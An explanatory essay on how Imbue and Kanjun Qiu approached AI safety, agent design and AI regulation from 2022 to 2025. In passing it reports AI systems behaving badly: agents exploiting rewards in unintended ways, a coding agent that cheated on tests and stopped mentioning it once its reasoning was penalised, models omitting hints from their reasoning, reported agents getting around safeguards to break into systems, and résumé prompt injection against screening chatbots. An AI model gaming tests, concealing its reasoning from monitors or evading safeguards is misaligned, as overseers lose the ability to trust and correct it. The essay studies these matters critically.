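# Kanjun Qiu and Imbue on AI safety, agency and human empowerment

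## 2021 to 2022: safety through scientific understanding

Imbue is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Chief executive Kanjun Qiu and chief technology officer Josh Albrecht founded it in 2021 under the name Generally Intelligent. It builds AI agents and tools for working with them, and since its launch it has published research, essays and policy filings on what would make such systems safe. Its answer has changed a good deal since 2022, when it focused on science. The company profile now online, Imbue's *We build tools that put software under your control*, is mostly about who controls software.

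The company launched publicly in October 2022, and AlphaGrowth, a funding database, dates the accompanying investment round to 20 October. Imbue's launch post, *Introducing Generally Intelligent*, described the company's goal as "generally capable AI agents with human-like intelligence". Its backers had contributed over $20 million and committed more than $100 million more, partly as options and partly conditional on technical milestones. The backers included Jed McCaleb of the Astera Institute, Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Drew Houston, the chief executive of Dropbox. They had also accepted that the project had no commercial milestones in the medium term, which left time for slow research.

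An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Most current models come from deep learning, in which training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the data. People don't write the resulting rules by hand and can't simply read them off afterwards. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves intend. This is hard in RL, for example, because the reward is only a proxy for what somebody wanted.

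### The engineering argument

*Our approach to safety* contains Imbue's first safety argument. The company begins with bridges, planes, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, which are complicated but extraordinarily safe. It says they are safe because engineers design them for safety from the ground up instead of adding it later, which engineers can do because they understand the principles behind every component. Deep learning has no comparable theory. An engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will buckle before it is built, but no one can work out from a network's weights what it will do in every new situation. The company adds that the field understands human values and ethics even less.

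If the premises hold, research into how neural networks learn is safety research, and agents should be interpretable by construction. That means designing them from the start so that people can read their goals, plans and expected side effects.

The page now shows only the date of its last update, 15 June 2026, which doesn't indicate when the company wrote it, because the 2022 launch post carries the same date. Some version was up in October 2022, since on launch day Generally Intelligent referred readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to its website for its approach to safety. Imbue's *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC* later cited the page by title, with an access date of 7 June 2023. The present wording may date from between October 2022 and June 2023. It mentions the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. FAS's *How Do OpenAI’s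 Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* dates the framework's release to January 2023, but NIST had circulated drafts during 2022, so the mention doesn't establish when the page was worded this way. The argument dates from the launch, since the launch post contains the same comparison with bridges.

Understanding plainly helps, but the company needed its comparison to support the stronger claim that safety is very difficult without it. Long before anyone had a theory of structures, Roman builders put up bridges that still stand. Aviation owes much of its safety record to accident investigation, spare systems and strict maintenance rules. People who borrow from these industries today often borrow the procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, adapts risk management from aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and grades twelve AI companies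 on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. A company could do well on these criteria without any theory of deep learning. But aviation inspectors know which cracks to look for because somebody understands metal fatigue. The company later widened its comparison. In its 2023 filing, it called for safety as an engineering discipline, with layers of failsafes as well as understanding.

### Avalon

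On launch day the company also released Avalon, a simulator and benchmark for reinforcement learning, as an example of its approach. Qiu and Albrecht are both among its eleven authors. It tests generalization, meaning whether an agent trained in one environment can cope with others. In many earlier benchmarks each task had its own reward and rules, which made it hard to tell what an agent carried over from one task to the next. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) kept the reward, physics and controls the same across twenty tasks and changed only the landscape.

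The setting is a 3D survival game. An agent gains energy by eating and loses it to predators and falls, and its reward at each moment is the change in its energy. To test climbing, the world generator puts food where the agent can reach it only by climbing. Sixteen of the twenty tasks each test a basic skill, such as throwing, hunting or stacking. The other four, including "navigate" and "survive", require several skills in sequence.

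For the human baseline, 32 volunteers wearing virtual reality headsets played for about 215 hours in 1,000 test worlds. The researchers scaled the scores so that the average human got 1 and an agent acting at random got 0. Their best agent, which used the IMPALA algorithm, averaged 0.228 over the twenty tasks. It scored 0.731 on eating nearby food, 0.042 on the four combined tasks, and zero on throwing. Ten times as much training had raised its overall average only from 0.203 to 0.228. Without a curriculum that gradually made the worlds harder, the agents learned almost nothing.

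Two smaller findings are more relevant to the scientific aim than the averages are. Agents trained only on the sixteen basic tasks did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents trained on both, so some skills carried over. Some agents also learned to open doors by jumping while gripping the latch. The researchers noted that these agents opened doors reliably without necessarily understanding how doors work.

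On the forum, Generally Intelligent defended the release on safety grounds, arguing that academic labs have little computing power and that Avalon would let them do fundamental research "without really changing the capabilities frontier". The company did not intend the agents' skills to transfer to the real world. The immediate risk was surely small, since the agents could not throw a rock. But a benchmark affects capabilities through the people who try to beat it, and Albrecht and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they hoped Avalon would encourage "more powerful and generally capable RL agents".

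The scores are now out of date, and the idea of a game as a sealed-off place to experiment may be too. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*, General Intuition, a laboratory that trains agents on billions of video game clips, was seeking money at a valuation of just over $2 billion. The laboratory has no connection to Avalon, but its investors seem to expect that what agents learn from games will be useful elsewhere.

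### The ethics paper

The second piece of work concerned language models, networks trained to predict what comes next in a text. In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) asked whether a high score on an ethics test is a reason to trust a language model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on the short common-sense examples in ETHICS, a public dataset. Most are one-sentence accounts of something the speaker did, and each is labeled "wrong" or "not wrong".

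The usual method is to show the model randomly chosen labelled examples and then the new scenario. In a method they called SimPrompting, the researchers instead favoured examples that shared important words with the new scenario, and asked again with fresh examples when the model was unsure.

| Who or what judged the scenarios | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| GPT-3, smallest model | 57.0% |
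| GPT-3, with random labels on the examples | 80.3% |
| GPT-3, largest model, earlier version | 85.8% |
| GPT-3, largest model, version current in 2022 | 92.5% |
| Human workers | 93.7% |
| GPT-3 with SimPrompting | 94.5% |

GPT-3 outperformed people, but the rest of the paper explains why that meant little. When the researchers asked the human workers for their reasons, they found that 44% of the workers' errors came from a different assumption about the scenario and 11% from clicking the wrong button. By contrast, 59% of GPT-3's errors with SimPrompting were on scenarios where no human had disagreed with the label. The model classified packing a dog into a suitcase as acceptable and hitting a piñata as unacceptable.

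The researchers then reworded scenarios by hand to make the model fail, which usually took minutes. GPT-3 correctly labeled it wrong for a speaker to ignore friends' warnings about driving drunk, but the label changed when the speaker, warned in the same way, "drove extremely slowly and carefully" home. Ten people rated each version, and all ten still called the careful drunk driver wrong. The strongest rewordings, like this one, left human judgment unchanged, but six of the thirty in the paper's appendix brought human agreement with the original label down to 60% or less. One changed adopting a cat from a shelter to wanting the cat and taking it. Agreement fell from 90% to 20%, which suggests that the new sentence described a theft.

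Larger models did not clearly help, and on some scenarios GPT-3 became more confident in the wrong answer as its size increased. Asking for reasons didn't help either, since the model often invented facts. When the researchers gave it a wrong answer and asked for a justification, it produced one, even for appalling acts.

Albrecht and colleagues concluded from this that anyone who wants to deploy a system for decisions with serious ethical or safety stakes must show that it is fit for them, and that a low average error rate is far from sufficient. Testing by motivated outsiders would provide some evidence, but they thought the only definitive evidence would probably be a better theory of how human reasoning corresponds to what happens inside the model. This is the same argument the safety page made, now supported by an experiment.

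The experimental results are now dated, and the ease with which three people broke GPT-3 is no guide to current systems. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored 95% on a small sample of the short scenarios when asked whether an act was acceptable, but only 78% when asked whether the person had done the right thing. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four later models, which are no longer the newest, and they scored 92% to 96% with the best prompts. Small edits to the scenarios lowered each model's score by only about two to four points under its more stable prompts. This was an easier test than the one in 2022, though, because nobody had searched for edits that would defeat a particular model.

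Scientific American reported on a study in which 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and more correct than a professional ethicist's. According to Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), people now regularly take moral dilemmas to AI, often believing it deserves more trust than other people do.

In *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, an undated update to the company's earlier result, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues gave the reworded scenarios to GPT-4, which got most of them right. Its errors included calling an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose a safe place to poke somebody. On whether they would now hand such decisions to the model, they wrote "Perhaps not yet", because they could not tell whether it reasoned better, had benefited from fine-tuning, or had improved for some other reason. When a person fails, by contrast, others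 can find out why and build a process around the weakness.

This is a fair point, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody has a theory of how a judge's brain reaches a verdict either. Societies trust judges because of track records, appeals and the threat of removal, and some of that could apply to machines. The 2022 paper does establish the narrower but still useful point that a test score describes only performance on the test. Thomas and colleagues give much the same warning about their own high scores, which measure agreement with labels and stability of response, not whether a model has any moral grounding.

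### Faster capabilities, and bridges that want nothing

If theory helps engineers make networks safe, it presumably helps them make networks powerful too. Imbue wrote at its launch that theoretical research "allows us to more effectively create such agents". In a small example of this, the ethics paper introduced SimPrompting to show that a good score can mean little, and the method raised the score. Rodionov and colleagues then used a similar approach with GPT-4, raising its accuracy on questions of justice from 70% to 86% by choosing fifty relevant examples.

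The forum post cites the work of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Anthropic, as an example of the kind of research the company admired. Olah thinks it is necessary to work with the largest models, as he explains in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Anyone who agrees has a reason to stay close to the frontier, and the company later trained large reasoning models.

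Research that advances both safety and capability can still be worth doing. But calling it safety research requires believing that it does more for safety than for raw capability, or that the safety benefits arrive soon enough. The company's early statements mostly assume this. The closest they come to an argument is the forum post's case for Avalon as a cheap and contained place to experiment. Generally Intelligent invited questions under that post, but the page shows no comments, so the company had no occasion there to answer the objection.

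The other difficulty is that an agent, unlike a bridge, can pursue goals and may look for weaknesses in its design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes how this can go wrong even when developers specify the right goal. A system that learns from human feedback might take control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what the humans wish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argues that self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful for a wide range of final goals. *AGI safety from first principles* limits this danger to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from such steps and which actually identify and take them. The door-latch trick that Avalon's agents used to get fruit was harmless, but their designers had not expected them to earn the reward that way.

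Interpretability by construction is the part of the company's approach that addresses this. If researchers can read an agent's plan, they may see the trick before it happens. The idea became more practical once people began to build agents out of language models. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Kirk-Giannini describes systems that keep their goals in readable, ordinary language, whereas an Avalon agent's learned goals were hidden in its network. But a written plan protects people only if it determines what the agent does, and GPT-3 had supplied justifications for answers that the researchers chose for it. To know whether a stated plan determines an agent's behavior, researchers need some of the theory that the company said was missing.

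That theory is still unfinished. Qiu has since devoted an episode of *Generally Intelligent*, the company's podcast, to a paper by Jamie Simon of Imbue, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors. They argue that a science of deep learning is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". According to the episode's introduction, "we still largely don't know why" deep learning works. Companies have nonetheless put agents into everyday use.

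## 2023 to 2024: inspectable agents and enforceable regulation

In September 2023 the company, by then called Imbue, raised $200 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion from investors including the Astera Institute, the chipmaker Nvidia and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Qiu from the following month, describes the new program. Imbue was training language models with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and optimizing them for reasoning.

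Qiu traced the change to Avalon. The game's agents had learned to climb hand over hand and to work complicated doors, though not consistently, and "they couldn't do any higher level things". Qiu's idea of reasoning included noticing that the goal has changed, judging how certain to be, and knowing when a decision is risky enough to ask the user. Little text on the internet spells out these steps, so Imbue generated its own examples. It also relied on code, which Qiu called the most explicit reasoning data online.

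This is hard to reconcile with 2022, when the company had defended Avalon as research that would barely advance the capabilities frontier. Qiu's reasons for training large models were usefulness and control. She saw weak reasoning as the biggest obstacle to agents that could pursue larger goals, and thought people would not rely on agents they couldn't trust. Training models could also be defended on safety grounds, since a company that wants agents to be interpretable by construction may need to shape the underlying model. But Qiu said that Imbue also built agents on other companies' models, and that perhaps half the work or more was making a model's output dependable once it could reason well. Imbue could have done much of that work without training its own model.

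The better defense is probably that Imbue was behind OpenAI, which had already released GPT-4. Imbue had released no models, so its training runs are unlikely to have advanced the state of the art much. This defense would no longer have held if Imbue had succeeded.

### Agents as personal computers

Imbue described its mission as rekindling the dream of the personal computer, which Qiu explained by comparing computers with household appliances. A woman born in 1900 would have spent much of her life carrying water, fetching wood for the stove and scrubbing dishes. Cheap energy and the appliances that run on it freed later generations from most of that work. Qiu argued that computers have not yet done the same for mental work because people have to micromanage them, and nothing happens unless somebody is sitting at the screen. In Qiu's view, an agent that could pay the bills and plan travel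 would release "intellectual energy", and people could spend their time on creative work and on each other.

Qiu also argued that if a computer can write its own code, anybody can program it in ordinary language, and the agent becomes a kind of programming language. At present, only people who write code can make a computer do exactly what they want. Chat seemed to Qiu a primitive way to program, like the ruled notepad lines on early word processors, which copied a familiar object. Users would need to see an agent's state, change it, and copy the agent partway through a task to try something else.

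These two arguments are in tension. A dishwasher takes over a chore and leaves every decision with its owner, and a programming language gives its user more to decide. An agent that makes travel plans takes over some of the decisions as well as the chore. Imbue's answer in 2023 was that users should be able to inspect what the agent was doing. It later came to think that agents built for automation could disempower their users.

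### Reading the plan

Imbue wanted its agents to reason in language, an idea it took partly from SayCan, an experiment in which robots reasoned in ordinary sentences. When an interviewer asked whether the language was for the agent or for the people inspecting it, Qiu said it was much more important for the people. She said agents trained end to end by reinforcement learning might one day work well and be fairly general, "but I think you don't want that". Imbue chose language for the sake of control, so a competitor who cared less about control could choose differently.

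Suppose Ana asks an agent to get her to a wedding in Portland by noon on Saturday. Before buying anything, the agent writes out a plan to fly to Portland, Oregon, on Friday night, take the cheapest fare and pay with her saved card. Ana immediately notices the mistake, since the wedding is in Portland, Maine. She corrects that line, and the agent reworks the rest of the plan. She then copies the agent at the point where it chooses a fare, has one copy look for the cheapest ticket and the other for a refundable one, and approves the refundable ticket. If the agent's plan had existed only as numbers in a network, she might not have discovered the mistake until after it had charged her card.

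Qiu described more modest real uses. One Imbue agent wrote software tests and went "off rails all the time", and the engineers wanted to know whether it had considered, for example, that a piece of code called another function. When the interviewers asked which of the company's agents was most successful, Qiu answered that "the agents don't work", except those that did very small things such as changing a button's color. Agents now take on far longer jobs, which makes inspection more valuable but also more tiring, since few people will read a plan with hundreds of steps.

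Ana caught the mistake because the agent had written down its assumption. She would have been less likely to notice a problem if the model had favored one airline for a reason missing from the plan. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested for this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

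OpenAI researchers got a more encouraging result the same year in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They had a second model read the reasoning of an agent learning to write code. This model caught the agent cheating on its tests far more often than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. But when the researchers penalized the agent for suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

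Both teams studied models that are no longer the newest, and a model can easily use a hint without writing it down. A plan for a long task is different, because the agent has to work through the written steps, and ordinary software can check that the ticket it buys is the ticket in the plan. So a written plan is decent evidence of what an agent will do next and much weaker evidence of why. Qiu proposed a tool that could help users investigate why, by letting them change parts of the agent's reasoning and see what it concluded instead. If the conclusion never changes, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

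### What Imbue asked of regulators

Inspection by users has no effect on a company that does not want to be inspected. By this time, Imbue had also begun to write about policy. It opened a forum called Perspectives for outside views on AI research, safety, policy and ethics. In its announcement, Imbue called for a "big tent", arguing that the fairly small community building AI risked shaping it too much.

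In mid-2023, Imbue submitted a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Imbue called on governments to start from the harms they want to prevent, such as bias and malicious use, and work back to the rules. It also said governments should not defer to its own industry on rules meant to restrain that industry.

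In Imbue's view, developers should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Government or third-party evaluators should have access to the systems themselves, because testing from outside would be ineffective, and a company can grant this access without publishing its trade secrets. Above some threshold of capability or use, such access should be compulsory. Regulators should also be able to shut down systems that break the rules, since a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

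In the comment, Imbue criticized disclosure most harshly, calling it a potential "decoy". Requiring companies to publish information can be meaningless if what they publish has no consequences, even though it feels like action. Imbue also worried about risk regulation, in which an expert agency sets procedures for managing a technology's dangers. A company can follow all the procedures and still sell a product that hurts somebody, and the injured person may then find it harder to get redress.

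Imbue opposed two measures "at this stage": licenses for AI systems and a new federal AI agency. It thought licenses would keep out small companies and suggest that a system was safe when nobody understood it well enough to say so. It also thought a new agency would clash with existing ones and might fall under the industry's influence. Imbue preferred to strengthen the existing agencies and use laws already on the books, such as those against deceptive practices. It argued that there was so much money in AI that heavy rules would probably not slow the field down and would mainly entrench the companies already ahead. As a new entrant, Imbue stood to gain from this advice.

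### Whether a duty to prove safety is a license

Imbue's duty of proof seems to require something like a license, because somebody has to judge the proof. If a government agency judges it before release, as regulators do with new drugs, the developer needs the agency's permission, which is effectively a license. A small company would have to pay for the evidence and wait for the decision, the burdens Imbue wanted to avoid.

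The duty could instead apply after release. A developer would release a system on its own judgment, then have to defend that decision to a court or regulator if an evaluator found a fault or somebody got hurt. The company would bear the burden of proof, and the penalty would be shutdown. This requires no license and fits what Imbue wrote about evaluators and enforcement. But it is weaker than keeping unproven systems off the market, because people would already be using the system when anybody checked it.

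On either reading, the standard of proof is a problem. Imbue objected to licenses partly because the science might be too immature to certify a system as safe, but in that case a developer couldn't prove it safe either. Albrecht and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that only a better theory would provide definitive evidence. Taken literally, the duty would have kept every large language model off the market, including any that Imbue trained. The company presumably meant something less than proof, perhaps strong evidence judged against an agreed standard, but it didn't set out such a standard.

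### SB 1047

California's legislature tried to write such a standard in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, that February. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. According to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with biological weapons, and put safeguards in place. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster.

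*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists further duties. The bill required developers to publish a safety protocol and follow it, undergo annual audits, and report new deployments to the state's attorney general within 30 days. The fine for a violation that led to harm was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the threshold, the first fine would have been $10 million, which a large company might well treat as a cost of doing business.

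Instead of requiring licenses, the bill relied on developers' own judgment. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported it and stressed how light its requirements were. Companies would assess their own risks and would not need any agency's permission to train or release a model. The bill also required far less than proof. Its legal standard was "reasonable care", as Gandhi pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors.

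Imbue supported the bill. The sponsors' statement after the veto lists it among the start-ups in favor, along with Magic.dev and Notion (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). This was consistent with the 2023 comment, since the bill combined outside audits and penalties with a threshold that spared small companies. The threshold also meant that Imbue had little to lose by supporting the bill, since a single training run covered by it would have used up at least half of the company's $200 million round.

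Opponents thought that start-ups would suffer anyway, because many of them build on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they shared the aim of responsible development but feared harm to the open-source community. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, asked for a veto and warned of greater reliance on proprietary systems. A developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it, or control what they do with it. If the law holds the developer responsible for the results, it is prudent to keep the model closed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which opposed an earlier version, went further and said that developers would have to guarantee against misuse.

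Wiener amended the bill in August, dropping a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury, as Bustamante reports. Gandhi argued that the bill also protected open developers. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to models still under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining an open model became responsible for it. This answers part of the objection, but stripping the safeguards from an open model can cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would then have remained responsible. Four days after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked.

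The leading AI companies disagreed about SB 1047, and Mowshowitz collected their positions in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted Congress to regulate frontier models instead. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but remained uneasy about enforcement before any harm had occurred. Imbue had asked for a duty to prove safety before release, which is a form of enforcement before harm and went much further than Anthropic would accept.

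### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk, and that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Imbue had made almost the same complaint about licenses a year earlier. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

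The state passed a successor, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic endorsed the law, as the company notes in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Another law firm, ZwillGen, lists what the legislature left out, including most of what Imbue had asked for.

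| Imbue's request in 2023 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers prove safety before release | Developers test models and take reasonable care | Developers disclose how they manage risks |
| Outside evaluators get access | Annual third-party audits | No required audits |
| Regulators can shut systems down | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No required shutdown ability |
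| Penalties that change behavior | Fines tied to the cost of training | No fines tied to the cost of training |
| No licensing for now | No license | No license |

SB 53 is mostly disclosure by the standard of the NTIA comment. Incident reports go to the state and whistleblowers can contradict what a company publishes, so the law isn't quite the decoy that Imbue described. But it doesn't require any outside evaluator to examine the model itself, and Imbue had warned that outside evaluation would be ineffective without access to the model.

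Wiener has since appealed to AI companies directly. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by his office, he and the two lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws urge the companies to agree, with independent verification, to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The appeal followed reports that OpenAI's agents had got around their safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the organizations that had written to Wiener in 2024 with concerns about SB 1047.

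## 2025: who controls the software

In her 2025 writing and interviews, Qiu turned to the problem of whose interests AI serves. A law like SB 1047 can make a company test its model without changing this. An agent could pass every test and still steer people towards hotels that pay its maker a commission.

Qiu (2025), in *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, writes that "the core challenge of AI lies in managing how it shifts power". The essay came out on 25 May 2025, and Imbue republished it on Substack on 18 January 2026. She argues that AI makes software far more powerful, and that by default this power goes to whoever can build and own the software. The owners' incentives differ from the users', so an agent tuned for profit might push sponsored products or sell access to data its user had trusted it with. People who can't change such an agent have let somebody with other aims make decisions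 about their lives. Qiu concludes that everyone should be able to create, modify and control their own agents, and compares this ability to the right to vote.

Her main evidence is social media, where recommendation algorithms already hold people's attention in ways they resent. Agents differ from most feeds in that many people pay for their agents, whereas advertisers pay for the feeds. A company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to keep its subscribers happy. But subscribers can only put pressure on the company by leaving, which is hard once an agent has spent years learning their habits. Qiu later named this problem agent capture.

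Imbue also admits in the essay that it had thought agents for automating computer tasks "would naturally distribute power", but came to see that they could undermine people much as the platforms had. The 2023 comparison with household appliances had relied on the earlier belief. In Masters of Scale's *The future of AI is human-centered*, an interview from about the start of February 2025, Qiu also said that people found a general agent hard to use because they couldn't tell which jobs to trust it with. Imbue therefore had a practical reason to drop the all-purpose assistant even if it had never worried about power. The worry may still be sincere, but the change of mind is weaker evidence for the political argument than the essay alone suggests.

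### A feed of one's own

One of Qiu's examples is a Twitter feed she would make herself, with more friends and thoughtful topics and fewer posts meant to provoke her. Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to build a feed like this. The agent writes a program that logs in to her account and collects new posts from the people she follows. The program then uses a language model to score each post against a page of rules in plain English. One rule drops posts that mainly insult somebody. The program shows Ana the thirty posts with the highest scores and stops.

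When the feed hides posts by her cousin, who is rude but funny, Ana reads the rules, finds the one that hid them and adds an exception. The platform doesn't let her do this. She can vote a post up or down, but she can't see what the algorithm learns from her vote.

The platform can still end the arrangement at any time by forbidding automated access, charging for it, or suspending Ana's account. Qiu said LinkedIn would block her if she used an agent on her own profile. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos 2025) adds that Amazon blocks ChatGPT, and that Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies like Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack data. Even if the platform doesn't interfere with Ana's feed, it decides who sees her posts.

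Qiu thinks self-made software would give users leverage, because platforms would have to treat people better once they could switch. But Ana has to stay on the platform because her friends are there. She has only stopped looking at its advertisements, which gives the platform a stronger reason to block her than to please her. Qiu conceded part of this problem when she told Boulos that people would still be drawn to a network where all their friends already are, "no matter how cheap software gets to make".

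Her other example, a filter agent, may be stronger. She would like an app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese. It would work on calls that already reach the phone, so it would need the cooperation of the phone's maker but not of any social network. Imbue has had trouble with one phone maker, Apple, which banned the company when it tried to register Sculptor, its coding tool, with the App Store. Imbue needed several days to get the ban lifted, and it relied on contacts inside Apple that a grandmother's family would not have.

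### Tenants, serfs and passengers

Qiu told that story on The Verge's podcast Decoder, and Imbue posted the transcript on 9 October 2025 as *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems*. The conversation seems to have taken place on 7 October, the day after OpenAI announced that other companies' apps would run inside ChatGPT. Qiu compared this to the iPhone's operating system and distinguished empowerment from control. Developers can now do things they couldn't before, and reach OpenAI's enormous audience. But their agents run on OpenAI's servers under its rules, and the developers pay its fees.

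She described people as renting their apps instead of owning them, and noted how odd it is to need a detox from one's phone, when somebody who needed a detox from a sofa would replace it. In the February interview she had made the same comparison about AI as a whole, saying that a few companies would own the large models and everyone else would be "renting the systems from them".

In *Human Agency vs "Agentic" AI*, an interview with Qiu from 15 January 2025, the writer Robert Wright used harsher images in two chapter titles, "The road to AI serfdom" and "Worrying about a 'Wall-E world'". The main difference between a serf and a tenant is that a serf can't leave. That difference probably matters more to Qiu's argument than ownership does, because people who can take their data and leave have much less to fear from renting.

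The second title refers to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after a spaceship's passengers so thoroughly that the passengers hardly move. Such a future troubles Qiu, who told Boulos that people would have food, housing and knowledge but would be "somewhat infantilized" and perhaps not free. She thinks that living without power teaches people helplessness, and cites research by Lisa Kahn, who found that people who graduate from college in a recession earn less for years afterwards. This is evidence that a bad start has lasting effects on pay, but it is only weak evidence about helplessness.

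Qiu said that plenty of people tell her they don't want to make their own software. She answered that changing software is only a means, and that her principle is "software should not control me, ever". Boulos suspected that people are content because platforms have narrowed what they can imagine choosing. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to disprove because he could say the same of any satisfied customer.

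### Law for lawless spaces

Boulos, a lawyer and computer scientist, supplied most of the legal argument. His conversation with Qiu, *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, relaunched Imbue's podcast. This was probably in 2025, since another episode followed on 14 November that year.

Boulos uses "lawless space" to mean a part of life that the usual rules don't reach, like a district where the police never go. Some people enjoy the freedom there, but when a bank opens a branch, a customer who leaves with a bag of coins is attacked. Much of digital life seems like this to him. If a stranger stood beside a restaurant table writing down the conversation, the diners would throw him out. Companies record people online all day and nobody reacts, partly because nobody sees it. Recording data is also cheap and lucrative.

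He thinks AI makes this worse because it lets an owner delegate decisions to a system at enormous scale. A lender's algorithm could keep rewriting its own criteria and refuse some applicants as an experiment, without ever taking into account how a refusal affected them. Applicants can't see how the system decided and have nobody to appeal to. Boulos and Qiu say such a system lacks resistibility, their term for how well people can resist rules that don't serve them.

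Boulos borrows his account of freedom from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is protection from interference, or from getting "whacked in the head with a stick". Positive liberty, as Boulos uses it, is the ability to realize one's potential. Berlin meant something closer to being one's own master, which fits Qiu's essay rather well. Boulos thinks AI companies advertise positive liberty and hope people will overlook the negative kind. He wants both, because a coding agent lets Ana build her feed, but without some legal protection she can keep it only as long as the platform allows.

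Boulos mainly wants the law to give people a right of access to their own data and to the digital systems they depend on. A platform could not turn Ana away because she uses an agent, just as a supermarket can't refuse to sell bananas to a friend she has sent. He argues that existing law doesn't provide this right, because antitrust law deals with monopolies and discrimination law protects particular groups, whereas blocking agents is an industry-wide practice that affects everyone. He points to the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require platforms above a certain size to build interfaces that let a third-party agent examine a person's data and potentially remove it.

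Boulos notes that senators first drafted the bill after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data without permission and used it to target them with political ads. The scandal is an awkward example for him, because the data left Facebook through an outside app that also collected information about its users' friends. Ana's feed likewise consists almost entirely of other people's posts. A right to one's own data doesn't obviously cover those posts, and a right broad enough to cover them needs firm rules about what an agent may do with what it reads.

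In her essay, Qiu also asks for laws protecting people from others' agents that try to addict them, distort their beliefs or subtly shape what they buy. This protection is harder to write into law, because ordinary advertising also tries to shape what people buy, and she doesn't say where persuasion turns into manipulation. But without some such rule, giving everybody an agent could go badly. On Decoder, she discussed job applicants who hide instructions to chatbots in their résumés to beat automated screening. Qiu, who once ran an AI recruiting company, called this a war of attrition that nobody is winning. Part of her remedy was to give individuals more AI of their own, which would make the sides more equal but might well prolong the war. She also wanted laws that give people recourse, which seem more likely to end it.

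### Who holds the models

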